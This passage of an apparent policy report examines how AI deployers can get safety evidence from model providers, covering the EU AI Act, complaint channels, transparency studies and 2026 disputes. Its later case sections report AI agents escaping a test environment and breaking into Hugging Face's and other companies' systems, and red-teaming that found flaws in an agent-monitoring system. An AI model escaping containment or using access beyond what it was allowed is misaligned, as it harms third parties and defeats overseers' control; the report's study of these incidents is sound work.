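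Schnurr suggests judging whether a request is fair or excessive by how much the supplier's component affects the risks of the finished product. The model that ranks job applicants shapes nearly everything the hiring software does, so its provider should have to answer a wide range of questions. The provider of a search engine that the software occasionally uses should have to answer few. Schnurr admits that regulators would still have to work out how to measure this effect.

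Trade secret protection also limits customers' access to information. Article 25 expressly protects trade secrets in its paragraphs on changed systems and product manufacturers, but not in its paragraph on supplier agreements. However, a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) states that suppliers' duties to share information shouldn't compromise their trade secrets, which limits how much customers gain from that omission. Schnurr notes that providers may regard even performance figures as sensitive. A customer that needs those figures to prove its product's accuracy should probably offer to receive them under a non-disclosure agreement.

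A more drastic way to refuse is to forbid high-risk uses altogether. Article 25 has no such exception for supplier agreements, but Schnurr thinks that providers should be able to rule out these uses in their terms, unless their conduct shows that they accepted them. A provider that advertised its model to recruiters, for example, couldn't rely on the exclusion. He would allow it to keep the duty proportionate and to leave suppliers free to run their businesses as they choose. He warns separately that providers may withhold their models from high-risk products, including medical ones, if the duty to share information looks uncertain or excessive. The exclusion creates much the same risk for deployers, because a provider with thousands of other customers could turn away a few recruitment firms to avoid the paperwork and lose little revenue.

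Article 25 already contains an exclusion of this kind for companies that change what a system is for. A company that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then give the company adequate technical documentation, tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", and let it test the system, where the company needs these things to comply. The Omnibus added these three requirements to the law. They come closer to what deployers want than anything in Article 53, but a provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

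Even at its strongest, Article 25 gives customers no explicit right to audit their suppliers. "Technical access" might include running special tests on the model, but a customer would have to negotiate for the right to inspect records or question staff. European banks already have such rights for critical services under DORA. The article also doesn't require the provider to make the model safer, but it does give the customer a better idea of the model's faults. The game by Laufer and colleagues assumed that the customer already knew about these faults.

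### Companies between the model and the product

Article 25 describes an agreement between two companies, but the supply chain often has three or more. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has used OpenAI's GPT models. If a firm builds high-risk hiring software on such a system, it has a contract with the system's owner but may have none with the model's developer. The firm may not know which models the system contains, and their developers may not know the hiring software exists.

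Schnurr compares two ways for the firm to get information from suppliers. The firm could sign a separate agreement with every supplier, which is closer to the literal wording of Article 25, or each company could collect information from its own suppliers and pass it along. He prefers the second because it follows existing contracts, and he would limit the Article 25 duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the firm about the high-risk product.

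Passing information along the chain is more practical for an AI agent that uses several models and looks things up online as it runs. But Schnurr's limit would leave the model's developer with no direct duty to the firm that most needs its evidence. He acknowledges that Article 25 largely fails to specify what companies further up the chain owe each other, and he wants regulators to clarify it. Existing contracts are another obstacle, because Anthropic's standard terms restrict whom a customer may show confidential information to. A firm that buys through an intermediary should therefore make sure the intermediary has permission to pass on what it receives.

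Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that it provides on request. Suppliers should report changes and incidents unprompted, because a customer can't ask about a filter change it doesn't know about. Detailed questions about one product are better handled on request. A sensible agreement would include both, and the AI Office could make this easier by publishing model contract terms, as Article 25 allows. The terms would be voluntary, but they would at least give a small firm an official draft to send its provider.

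For the most sensitive material, such as unfixed vulnerabilities, the provider could show its evidence to a trusted third party that confirms to the customer that the safeguards are adequate. Article 25 doesn't create this arrangement, but Schnurr thinks the two companies could set it up by contract. They would need to agree on a competent third party. The two California laws signed in September 2026, on standards for verification organisations and a registry of evaluators, might help American deployers choose one. A registry doesn't by itself oblige a provider to admit an evaluator or let customers see the findings.

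### Complaining to the AI Office

A downstream provider that doesn't get its documentation can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2) of the Act. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, describes the procedure. The firm submits a signed form explaining why it qualifies as a downstream provider and what the model's provider did wrong, with evidence if possible. The Commission then examines the complaint.

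The complaint channel covers Articles 53 to 55, which include the duties to evaluate the most advanced models and report serious incidents. A firm may therefore complain that a provider neglected these evaluations, but it has no right to see the results and would struggle to supply enough information to support the complaint. Failure to provide an Annex XII document is much easier to prove, because the firm can attach its request and the reply. The channel doesn't cover a refusal to sign an Article 25 agreement.

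A company that only uses a finished system can't use this channel, but it may be able to use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. The tool accepts complaints about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, including many whose maker also developed the model. The accounting firm could therefore use it to complain about ChatGPT, but not about OpenAI's compliance with its documentation duties under Article 53.

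A complaint gives a small firm leverage that it lacks as a customer, because the threat of a fine does not depend on how much the firm spends with the provider. PPC Land puts the maximum fine for most infringements of the Act at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. With revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, Anthropic could in theory face a fine of about $1 billion. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a fine would cost it as much, on average, as losing a customer that pays $1 million a year. A first fine would probably be far below the maximum, and the Commission may decide not to pursue a complaint.

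A firm that complains to the Commission would probably be identified to the provider. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but PPC Land points out that the company under investigation can see the file to defend itself. Anthropic's standard terms let it end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, so a vendor whose whole product runs on Claude would be taking a serious risk by complaining. The Commission also has an anonymous reporting tool for individuals with a professional connection to providers or deployers, and some of the vendor's employees might qualify.

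A firm can complain more safely if it has a tested substitute for its provider's model. Firms can also reduce the risk by filing as a group on the same day, since a provider could hardly drop them all as customers without attracting the AI Office's attention. A trade association could coordinate the complaints, but its members would probably have to sign them because the association itself doesn't build on the model.

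## Surveys, interviews and disclosure statistics

Few deployers will file a complaint with the AI Office. Most that want safety information will ask their provider for it, and there is little direct evidence of how often AI providers agree to such requests. Climate reporting is better documented, because large companies have been asking their suppliers for climate information since at least 2008.

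### Climate questions from large customers

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a non-profit that runs a shared reporting system. Corporations that join its supply chain programme use the system to ask suppliers about their greenhouse gas emissions and their exposure to climate change. Suppliers do not have to respond.

In *Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change*, Jira and Toffel (2013) tested predictions about which suppliers would answer information requests from multinational corporations, based on features of both the buyers and the suppliers. The requests had gone to thousands of suppliers in 49 countries. Suppliers were more likely to share information when requests from buyers were more common, when the buyers seemed committed to using the answers, when the suppliers' industry was more profitable, and when their country regulated greenhouse gases. The same four factors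 influenced how complete the answers were and whether suppliers agreed to make them public.

The study used records of real requests, which is a strength, but the requests were not randomly assigned. A supplier that receives requests from many customers may be a large firm that would have reported its emissions anyway.

CDP's own figures show a similar pattern. According to CDP Turkey, 57% of suppliers disclosed information about forests when one member asked, and 75% did when several members asked. If each request had an independent 57% chance of success, at least 82% of suppliers would have disclosed when several members asked. The real figure is lower, so some suppliers probably refuse however many customers ask.

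The programme's response rate on climate has also risen as more buyers joined. In 2008, 19 members questioned 2,318 suppliers and 634 of them, or 27%, replied. By 2019 there were 125 members and the rate was 53%, according to CDP (2019). Even with 125 large organisations asking, nearly half the requests went unanswered. Public concern about the climate also grew over those years, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to the extra members. IESE, a Spanish business school, describes later research on CDP data which found that suppliers complied 52% of the time.

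Customers' requests for disclosure seem to have changed what suppliers did as well as what they reported. *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures Along Supply Chains* (Deng, 2025) compared suppliers whose customers had joined the programme with similar suppliers. Direct emissions fell among the first group after their customers joined, and the effect was stronger where customers had more reason to monitor emissions. The research that IESE describes estimates the fall after disclosure at about 2.5% and found that some buyers ended relationships with suppliers.

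AI deployers could copy CDP's method more easily than they could get the same results. CDP's members include Microsoft, L'Oréal and Lego, which are probably much larger than most of the suppliers they question, whereas a software firm that questions Anthropic is the smaller party. Emissions also have an agreed unit, so a supplier can give every customer the same answer, but a clinic and a bank that use AI want to know about different failures.

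The finding about commitment is more useful because even a small customer can show that it will use an answer. A company that makes chart summaries could tell its provider that it will limit chart length once it knows the length at which the model starts to omit items. Duolingo did roughly the opposite when it fast-tracked its security review of Claude Code.

The finding about regulation may also apply to AI providers. A supplier that already has to measure its emissions for a government can send the same figures to a customer with little extra work. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to compile test results for the authorities, so they can hardly tell a customer that compiling them would be too much work.

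### Popular models and their documentation

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more popular models have better documentation, as they should if customer interest were enough to produce it. The study covers the 500 most-downloaded models in the 11 January 2026 ranking on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models.

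A model card is a document that a developer posts with a model to describe its abilities, limits and risks. Chae and colleagues counted the safety-related words in each card, using a list of risks from NIST, the US standards agency. They also recorded whether each model had a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses.

| What the model came with | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
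| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 376 |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 |

They then compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related words in its documentation, and fitted several kinds of curve. Every curve had an R² below 0.01, which means that downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of these words.

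The developer's identity was much more informative. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Chae and colleagues conclude that documentation depends on arbitrary choices by developers and is not "demand-driven".

That conclusion goes further than the data. The sample contains only popular models, so it can't show how they differ from obscure ones. Developers also usually write a model card at release, before most of the downloads, and can reuse the text for a whole family of models. Qwen alone has 96 models in the sample. If they share a template, they reflect one decision about documentation, however much their downloads differ.

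The word count is also a crude measure. A card's warning that the model "may generate harmful content" adds to its count of safety words even if nobody ran any tests. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections consist of such warnings and don't describe the tests or the failures observed.

More importantly for deployers, downloads are a poor measure of paying customers. A download is free, so a developer loses no revenue when someone chooses another model. The developer often doesn't know who downloaded its model, and those users have no contract to cancel. A student experimenting with a model counts as much as a bank, and a firm whose test servers fetch the model every night may count hundreds of times. A hospital that downloads the model once and runs it for three years counts only once.

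People who download a model can also test it without asking anyone, so they have less reason to press for documentation. The study is therefore good evidence that popularity alone doesn't lead developers to document their models, but it provides little evidence about whether paying customers can get documentation by asking for it.

### What providers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores 13 developers on 100 items. Several of these developers sell to businesses. A company gets one point for each item it discloses adequately. Of the 100 items, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the company's flagship model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

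Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each item and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion and then let the companies respond.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The averages can't be used to measure how much more secretive the industry became, because both the test and the set of companies changed between 2024 and 2025. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and several became stricter. For example, developers could earn a point in 2024 for any clear description of several abilities, but in 2025 they had to say which abilities they had specifically trained for.

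Some companies clearly became less transparent. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined told the researchers that this type of transparency was not appropriate for firms focused on enterprise customers. This position is odd if enterprise customers are expected to demand evidence.

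The total score isn't much use to a deployer, because about a third of it (34 points) depends on how the provider built the model. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of those points. A firm that uses a model to summarise patient charts doesn't need to know how many chips were used to train it, but it does need the items below.

| What the index checked | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
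|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests, published at release | 12 |
| Security measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Rules for numbering versions and retiring them | At most 7 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |

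Anthropic and OpenAI are among the few companies with points for both risk tests and tests of safeguards, so they do better here than in their total scores, which are 46 and 35. Google, with a total of 41, has neither point. However, IBM is the only company that published enough for a customer to repeat its risk tests.

The perfect score for change logs is less reassuring than it looks, because a company can earn the point with a log that lists model releases but omits changes to the filters around the model. Companies did worse on the seven items about monitoring after release, which include how they report security incidents and misuse, earning 43% of the points on average. OpenAI earned 71%, Anthropic 57% and xAI none.

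All these scores describe public information about models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which were flagships in May 2025. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that providers are increasingly sharing information in private. A provider could therefore publish less while telling its largest customers more. The warning also mentions voluntary commitments and new laws, so much of this information may be going to governments instead.

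### Whether business customers make a difference

Wan and colleagues did find a pattern that fits the idea of customer demand. The four companies that focus on business customers scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. IBM, which advertises "enterprise-grade trust", scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The researchers suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

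The business-focused group has only four companies. All four prepared their own reports, and companies that did so generally scored higher. Of the seven mixed companies, only Google and OpenAI prepared theirs. Those two averaged 38, compared with 68 for the business-focused four, so who prepared the report doesn't explain the whole gap.

The classification is also rough. The researchers counted a company as mixed if it had both a consumer app in Google's app store and an API for its flagship model. Anthropic therefore counts as mixed, although large business customers bring in most of its revenue. Amazon counts as business-focused, but it scored 39, below both Anthropic and Google.

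A better explanation may be that openness helps IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs stand out, because customers think of other companies first. The market leaders can sell without it. So far, IBM's high score doesn't seem to have caused a problem for its rivals, although the theory of unravelling predicts that one seller's disclosure will force the next to follow. The five largest American developers in the index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

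The researchers' requests had a visible effect. After they sent out the first scores in 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 items each, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points. In 2024, the companies had made new information public on about 17 items each. Some of this was easy to give, such as a statement that the company had used no human labour to create its training data. Still, the researchers got these answers through precise questions, repeated contact and a public ranking, even though they could not threaten to withhold a purchase. A group of deployers could use the same methods.

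### What people in the supply chain say

Interviews can show what buyers rely on when they don't have documents. For *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people at 10 organisations that develop, deploy or use large language models. The interviewees included data scientists, lawyers, risk staff, product managers and ordinary users. The researchers recruited them through contacts and recommendations, so the sample isn't representative. Several of the researchers worked at ServiceNow, a software company.

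Buyers in these interviews mainly wanted proof that the product worked. An interviewee at one customer organisation recalled colleagues saying, "I want to see it proven out before I bring it into my organization." Their reluctance faded because they saw gains in efficiency. Such hesitation can slow a supplier's sales, and Balayn and colleagues describe buyers' worries about poor performance and bias as unexpected obstacles for upstream companies. But a supplier can overcome it with a good demonstration, without sharing any test reports.

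Buyers mostly received signs that the supplier was competent and meant well. Suppliers hired researchers, published papers, signed contracts, announced principles for responsible AI and set up review boards, then used marketing to tell customers about these steps. Elation's trust in Anthropic's reputation fits this pattern.

Some interviewees recognized that these signs were weak. Many thought that certain companies cared more about profit than about anyone's welfare. Others accepted that a company meant well but doubted that it could govern its models properly while racing to release them. Interviewees knew, for example, that companies employed data stewards, but they did not know whether anyone rigorously checked the stewards' work and reported how much copyrighted material remained in the training data.

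These were early findings, and the interviewers were studying trust, so they didn't count requests for safety documents or refusals. In their fuller account of the 71 interviews, *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) warn that buyers may rely on a model too much or too little when they don't understand the supply chain or when power is unequal. Many deployers lack that understanding and also have less power than their providers.

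Developers who build on models face more immediate difficulties. In *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) read 8,373 reports of problems and requests from 31 open-source software projects. They found 840 about reusing a trained model and sorted them into seven groups, including poor performance, heavy hardware demands, trouble with the surrounding software and inadequate documentation. In one project, a developer proposed replacing the language model BERT with a lighter tool because BERT slowed everything down.

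Problems with models took significantly longer to resolve than other problems in the same projects. Banyongrakkul and colleagues note that developers often treat a model as a black box with little documentation, which makes faults hard to trace. Better documentation would presumably help even people with no particular interest in safety.

The study can't show whether providers refuse to answer safety questions, because the developers were writing to the people who maintain the software projects, not to the companies that made the models. The projects also came from a dataset collected in July 2023, and one project supplied 239 of the 840 reports. The reports do show which problems developers pay attention to. A firm whose product is slow or keeps crashing will probably raise those problems first when it talks to a provider.

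### What a deployer can learn by testing

A deployer with good engineers can test the model on its own cases through the ordinary interface, without waiting for the provider's answers. A model may score well on a published test because the answers were in its training data, and none of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how far its tests overlapped with its training data. A hospital's private charts are very unlikely to have been on the internet, so in this respect a good score on them is better evidence than the provider's results.

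Repeated tests can also reveal changes the provider didn't announce. Suppose a model leaves an allergy out of 2% of summaries, and a change to the service doubles that to 4%. A firm that tests 500 charts before the change and 500 after would expect about 10 omissions and then 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 16, so the firm couldn't be sure the service had changed. With 2,000 charts each time, it would expect about 40 omissions and then 80, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 5,000.

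A clinician who spent five minutes on each of those 2,000 summaries would need 167 hours. But if the health record lists the patient's allergies, a program can check every night whether each one appears in the summary. Experts matter most here for finding failures that a program can count. It's much harder to automate a check for summaries that mislead readers about how ill the patient is.

Expertise also helps with public documents. The AI agent used for the transparency index found relevant information that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 items per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It was good at finding facts scattered across many web pages but weaker at reading a few technical documents closely. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers had to check everything. A deployer with one knowledgeable employee to check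 an agent's results could probably assemble a decent file on each provider.

Even good tests leave many things hidden. When the omission rate doubles, the firm can't tell whether the provider changed the model, adjusted a filter or began serving a compressed version that is cheaper to run, and each calls for a different response. The firm also can't see a fault that has so far appeared only in other customers' products, or one that its own test cases never trigger. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to bypass its safeguards, so a deployer can't freely test how easily an attacker could do so. Tests also can't reveal what the provider's staff knew when they approved the release.

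### Whether expertise gets more out of providers

None of these studies compared what providers gave to expert and inexpert customers, so the evidence that expertise helps customers obtain information is indirect. The climate research offers some support because suppliers shared more with buyers that seemed committed to using the information, and a customer with a test team can show that it knows how to use a report. The transparency index also offers support, since informed and persistent questioners got companies to disclose more.

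A skilled deployer can also offer useful information in return. IBM and Writer told the index's researchers that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. A firm that has collected several hundred failures from a clinical product, with patients' details removed, has evidence that the provider would find hard to produce itself. The firm could exchange those cases for an explanation of what caused the failures. The provider would get free test data without having to share its internal files.

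But expertise fills only the gap in knowledge that Balayn and colleagues describe. As in the earlier bargaining example, it doesn't make a small customer's business more valuable to the provider, and it can make the customer want an audit less.

Small, precise requests are still worth making. A firm could send its provider 40 charts that the model summarised correctly on Monday and wrongly on Thursday, and ask whether anything changed in between. An engineer at the provider could check that in a few minutes without revealing a trade secret, and the provider would find a refusal awkward to explain when the contract came up for renewal.

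## Cases in which customers or outsiders pressed AI providers

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War (the Pentagon), asked Anthropic to lift its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and in March the department began to exclude the company from military work. The Pentagon was a powerful customer prepared to stop buying, as Brundage's claim about business customers requires, but it used that power to ask for fewer safeguards.

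### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US forces already had Claude in classified systems and reportedly used it in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters. The Pentagon wanted access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, according to a CNBC report repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

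An ordinary customer can only take its own business elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. On 3 March, Hegseth invoked this power under two laws and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

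Anthropic kept its limits anyway. It could afford to, because its revenue was growing fast and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing to date. It may also have expected to lose employees, or other customers who cared about the limits, if it gave way.

The Pentagon also lost out. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, which suggests that it had no good substitute ready. By 20 November, Michael said, the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". Each side had less leverage than it had hoped, and the Pentagon, the most powerful buyer in any of these cases, failed to change Anthropic's terms.

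Two court rulings support different views of whether the department was bargaining as a customer or punishing Anthropic for its speech. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the department had acted because it wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation unlawful retaliation. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. It concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order and that the company's public advocacy on AI safety had played no part, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

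The courts were applying different laws, so both rulings can stand.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | District court, Northern California, 27 August | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
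| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had read a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

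### A complaint about reliability

The appeals court relied partly on evidence about how Claude behaves. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms. According to Steptoe, the court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

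The court also gave weight to Anthropic's continuing influence over ClaudeGov, the government version of its model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment, but the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

A hospital software firm could have a similar worry about its chart summaries. The usual answer would be evidence, such as refusal rates on realistic tasks and notice before every update. According to published accounts of the dispute, the Pentagon's demand was about permitted uses, and when that failed, it moved to exclude the provider. The department also persuaded the court that no less restrictive measure would address the risk.

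Test results can show how often a model refuses an order, but they would not have settled the main argument, which was whether a company should let a model run a weapon. The department had also been running Claude in its own systems, so it may have known more about the refusals than it could have learned from any report.

The dispute also affected companies that had no part in it. The Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and it set a 30 September deadline for ending its own work with the company. According to Mondaq's alert, contractors have no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer directs them to in writing. An aircraft parts maker that drafts its manuals with Claude might therefore have to use another model for military orders but could keep Claude for civilian ones.

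That weakens the contractor's bargaining power with AI providers. If it had chosen Anthropic for documenting its models better than a rival, it could no longer reward Anthropic with its military business, because the contractor's biggest customer had ruled Anthropic out for other reasons.

### What Hugging Face asked of OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking skills. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* sets out the timeline. The agents reportedly escaped from their test environment around 9 July and were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found the evidence in its own logs on the weekend of 18 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the FBI. The agents also got into four accounts at four outside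 services.

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI executives and then published his requests on X on 25 July. He wanted $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for OpenAI to release the details of the attack so the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face was the injured party, and its leverage came from publicity and perhaps from the FBI. That leverage didn't depend on having a contract it could cancel.

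OpenAI met much of Delangue's second request. It promised to publish a technical report "for everyone", according to ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change*, and released the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. It also let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, investigate. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever provided the computing power. OpenAI might well have published the report without Delangue's post, since it announced on the day of the post that it was already reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

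METR and Redwood, which had no right of access, planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their investigation but spent six days there over three visits, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had left after two days, they would have based their report on less complete records.

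OpenAI then redacted non-public information. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone at OpenAI's suggestion, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access they eventually received. They also admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident, and that this had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. European banks that audit Amazon have less reason to worry about losing access, because the law requires their contracts to let them audit again.

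### What reached business customers

OpenAI's contractual duty to report incidents covers only breaches of customers' personal data, so it did not require OpenAI to report that its agent had broken into someone else's systems. A firm that runs OpenAI's agents would want to know about such an incident. It could have read Hugging Face's account on 16 July, but it would not have learned whose agent was involved until OpenAI publicly confirmed it on 21 July.

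Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had hacked into companies after engineers mistakenly gave them internet access. It told ITPro that the agents had run without the safeguards it puts on models for general release. It also said that the most recent model had stopped once it identified the environment as real. These details help a deployer judge whether the same thing could happen in its own product, but they came from Anthropic, and a customer had no means of checking them.

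Both companies may have told their larger customers more in private, but it is difficult to trace what those customers asked for because the standard contracts keep such exchanges confidential. The public advice to companies was mostly about their own defences. The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body whose list of controls the banks' auditors use, recommended three steps to corporate security chiefs, none of which involves asking a provider for anything. According to TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, the Alliance advised them to secure their riskiest agents at once, start monitoring agents' behaviour within the month, and rehearse for incidents within the quarter.

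Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, summarized the reasoning as "Guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law." A hospital should keep an agent out of its prescribing system, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to do so. But it can't tell from its own logs whether the model it rents has the same fault as the one that escaped, or whether the provider has fixed the cause.

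### METR's place inside Anthropic

METR obtained the most generous access known to have gone to any outsider, and it took years to build up. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early post on the Alignment Forum, describes the group's first work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. The post also describes the limits of METR's work on GPT-4, done when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. The evaluators wrote at the time that they could not judge the model's risks reliably until they had tested the final version and fine-tuned it themselves.

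By 2026 METR had much more access. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that, while reviewing the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automating AI research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In March, one METR employee reported that three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents had revealed several new vulnerabilities.

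On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". Six people from METR have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters report. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

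Anthropic can't veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. For example, METR might say that a redacted figure is essential to judging the risk, so customers would know to ask about it.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR has the highest.

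| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. Those terms would probably also apply to an auditor appointed by a group of deployers, even an experienced one, unless the group negotiated better terms.

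METR's terms seem closest to the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, since the third would require full access to the models. Anthropic's standard contract lets a paying customer audit how Anthropic handles the data the customer sends, which METR can't see. But it gives the customer no right to see the evaluations and safety decisions that METR was brought in to examine.

Deployers still benefit from the arrangement. METR publishes its assessments, so a clinic with ten employees can read them for free, and nobody has to organise a coalition to pay for them. METR may also write about incidents, including ones that Anthropic has no contractual duty to report to its customers. But the topics METR covers limit how useful its assessments are to deployers. Its list of publications shows two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report after the announcement, one on misalignment in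 high-stakes settings and one on automated research. Those are reasonable priorities for a group worried about catastrophes, but the reviews give a hospital no new information about omitted allergies.

Both reviews are labelled "external", so the embedded team's first report may not have appeared yet. The publication terms are promising, but they remain untested until it does.

### What preceded the access

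Anthropic says it uses trusted evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything, since some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It had also made a public promise in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later.

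In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one of these people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

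Several kinds of pressure could account for the change:

- More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.
- The White House accord of 29 September made independent evaluation one of four safety measures on its single page. The Indian Express notes that it didn't say how anyone should carry out the reviews.
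- Reuters was reporting on the talks. Its story came out in the same week as Anthropic's announcement, so the shift of early October came first, though its reporters may already have been asking questions.
- On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

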